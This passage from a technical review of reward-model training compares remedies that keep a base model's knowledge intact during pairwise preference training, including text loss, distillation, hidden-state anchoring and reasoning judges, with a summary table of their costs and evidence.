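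The Skywork results, however, suggest that pairwise training did not erase much of the backbone's factual knowledge. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, the 8B scalar model trained on 26 million pairs scored 76.6%, compared with 67.5% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at its highest effort setting. o3-mini led by 89.8% to 75.5% on reasoning questions and by 100% to 78.6% on coding. If training had erased much of that knowledge, the scalar model should have done worst on the knowledge questions relative to o3-mini.

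Reasoning may also make a judge safer to optimise against. *GRAM-R²* (2025) reports that a policy trained with PPO against its reasoning reward model kept improving its score from a separate "oracle" model. The paper credits both the written reasoning and earlier self-training on unlabelled data. The oracle was a discriminative reward model trained on preference data, so its scores don't directly measure human preference.

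Written critiques, unlike bare scores, provide a way to check the judge's reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026) compares the claims in a judge's critique with a list of points taken from human feedback on the same answers. If the human list has four points and the critique contains six claims, three of which match perfectly, the score is $2 \times 3/(6+4) = 0.6$. A judge that picks the right answer because of its formatting should score badly.

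### The remedies side by side

The table sets out what each remedy constrains, what it costs beyond ordinary pairwise training, and the evidence that it helps.

| Remedy | What it keeps close to the original | Added cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text loss on chosen answers or general text | Text predictions, and the features they need | Language-model head during training | Gains with several base models, losses with one 3B model |
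| Generative distillation | Nothing directly, since the target is the teacher | Teacher's answers and an extra sequence per pair | Gains of 1.5 and 2.7 points on RewardBench, without repeated seeds |
| Hidden-state anchoring | Last-layer hidden states of both answers | 14% more training time | Average gain of 0.9 points over 24 transfers with weak labels |
| L2-SP | Weights | Storing and comparing the original weights | Close to ANCHOR in one setting |
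| Early stopping or lower-rank LoRA | Nothing specific, but the network changes less | None | Smaller gains with Llama, losses with Qwen |
| Better preference data | Nothing | Collecting and checking labels | Large gains on every benchmark, with no anchored model for comparison |
| Writing before scoring | The use of the language-model head | Over 100 times the computation per score | Gains in mathematics and coding, but dependent on good critiques |

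Le and colleagues didn't include a text loss among their controls, and none of the methods in Zhou and colleagues' main comparison penalises movement of the hidden states or weights. Comparing results across the two papers can't show which anchor is better, because the training setups differed. ANCHOR's students had 8 billion parameters, learned from weak labels and made three passes over the data, while RM-Distiller's had 3 billion, learned from a strong teacher and made one pass.

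A direct comparison would train the same student on the same pairs with each anchor, and tune both anchors' loss weights with equal care. The text loss should use general text, as one version of GRM did, because a teacher's answers would add knowledge that a frozen copy can't supply. If ANCHOR then matched the text loss, generating text would have no special role in protecting the backbone. A third condition using the teacher's answers would show how much of generative distillation's benefit comes from the teacher.
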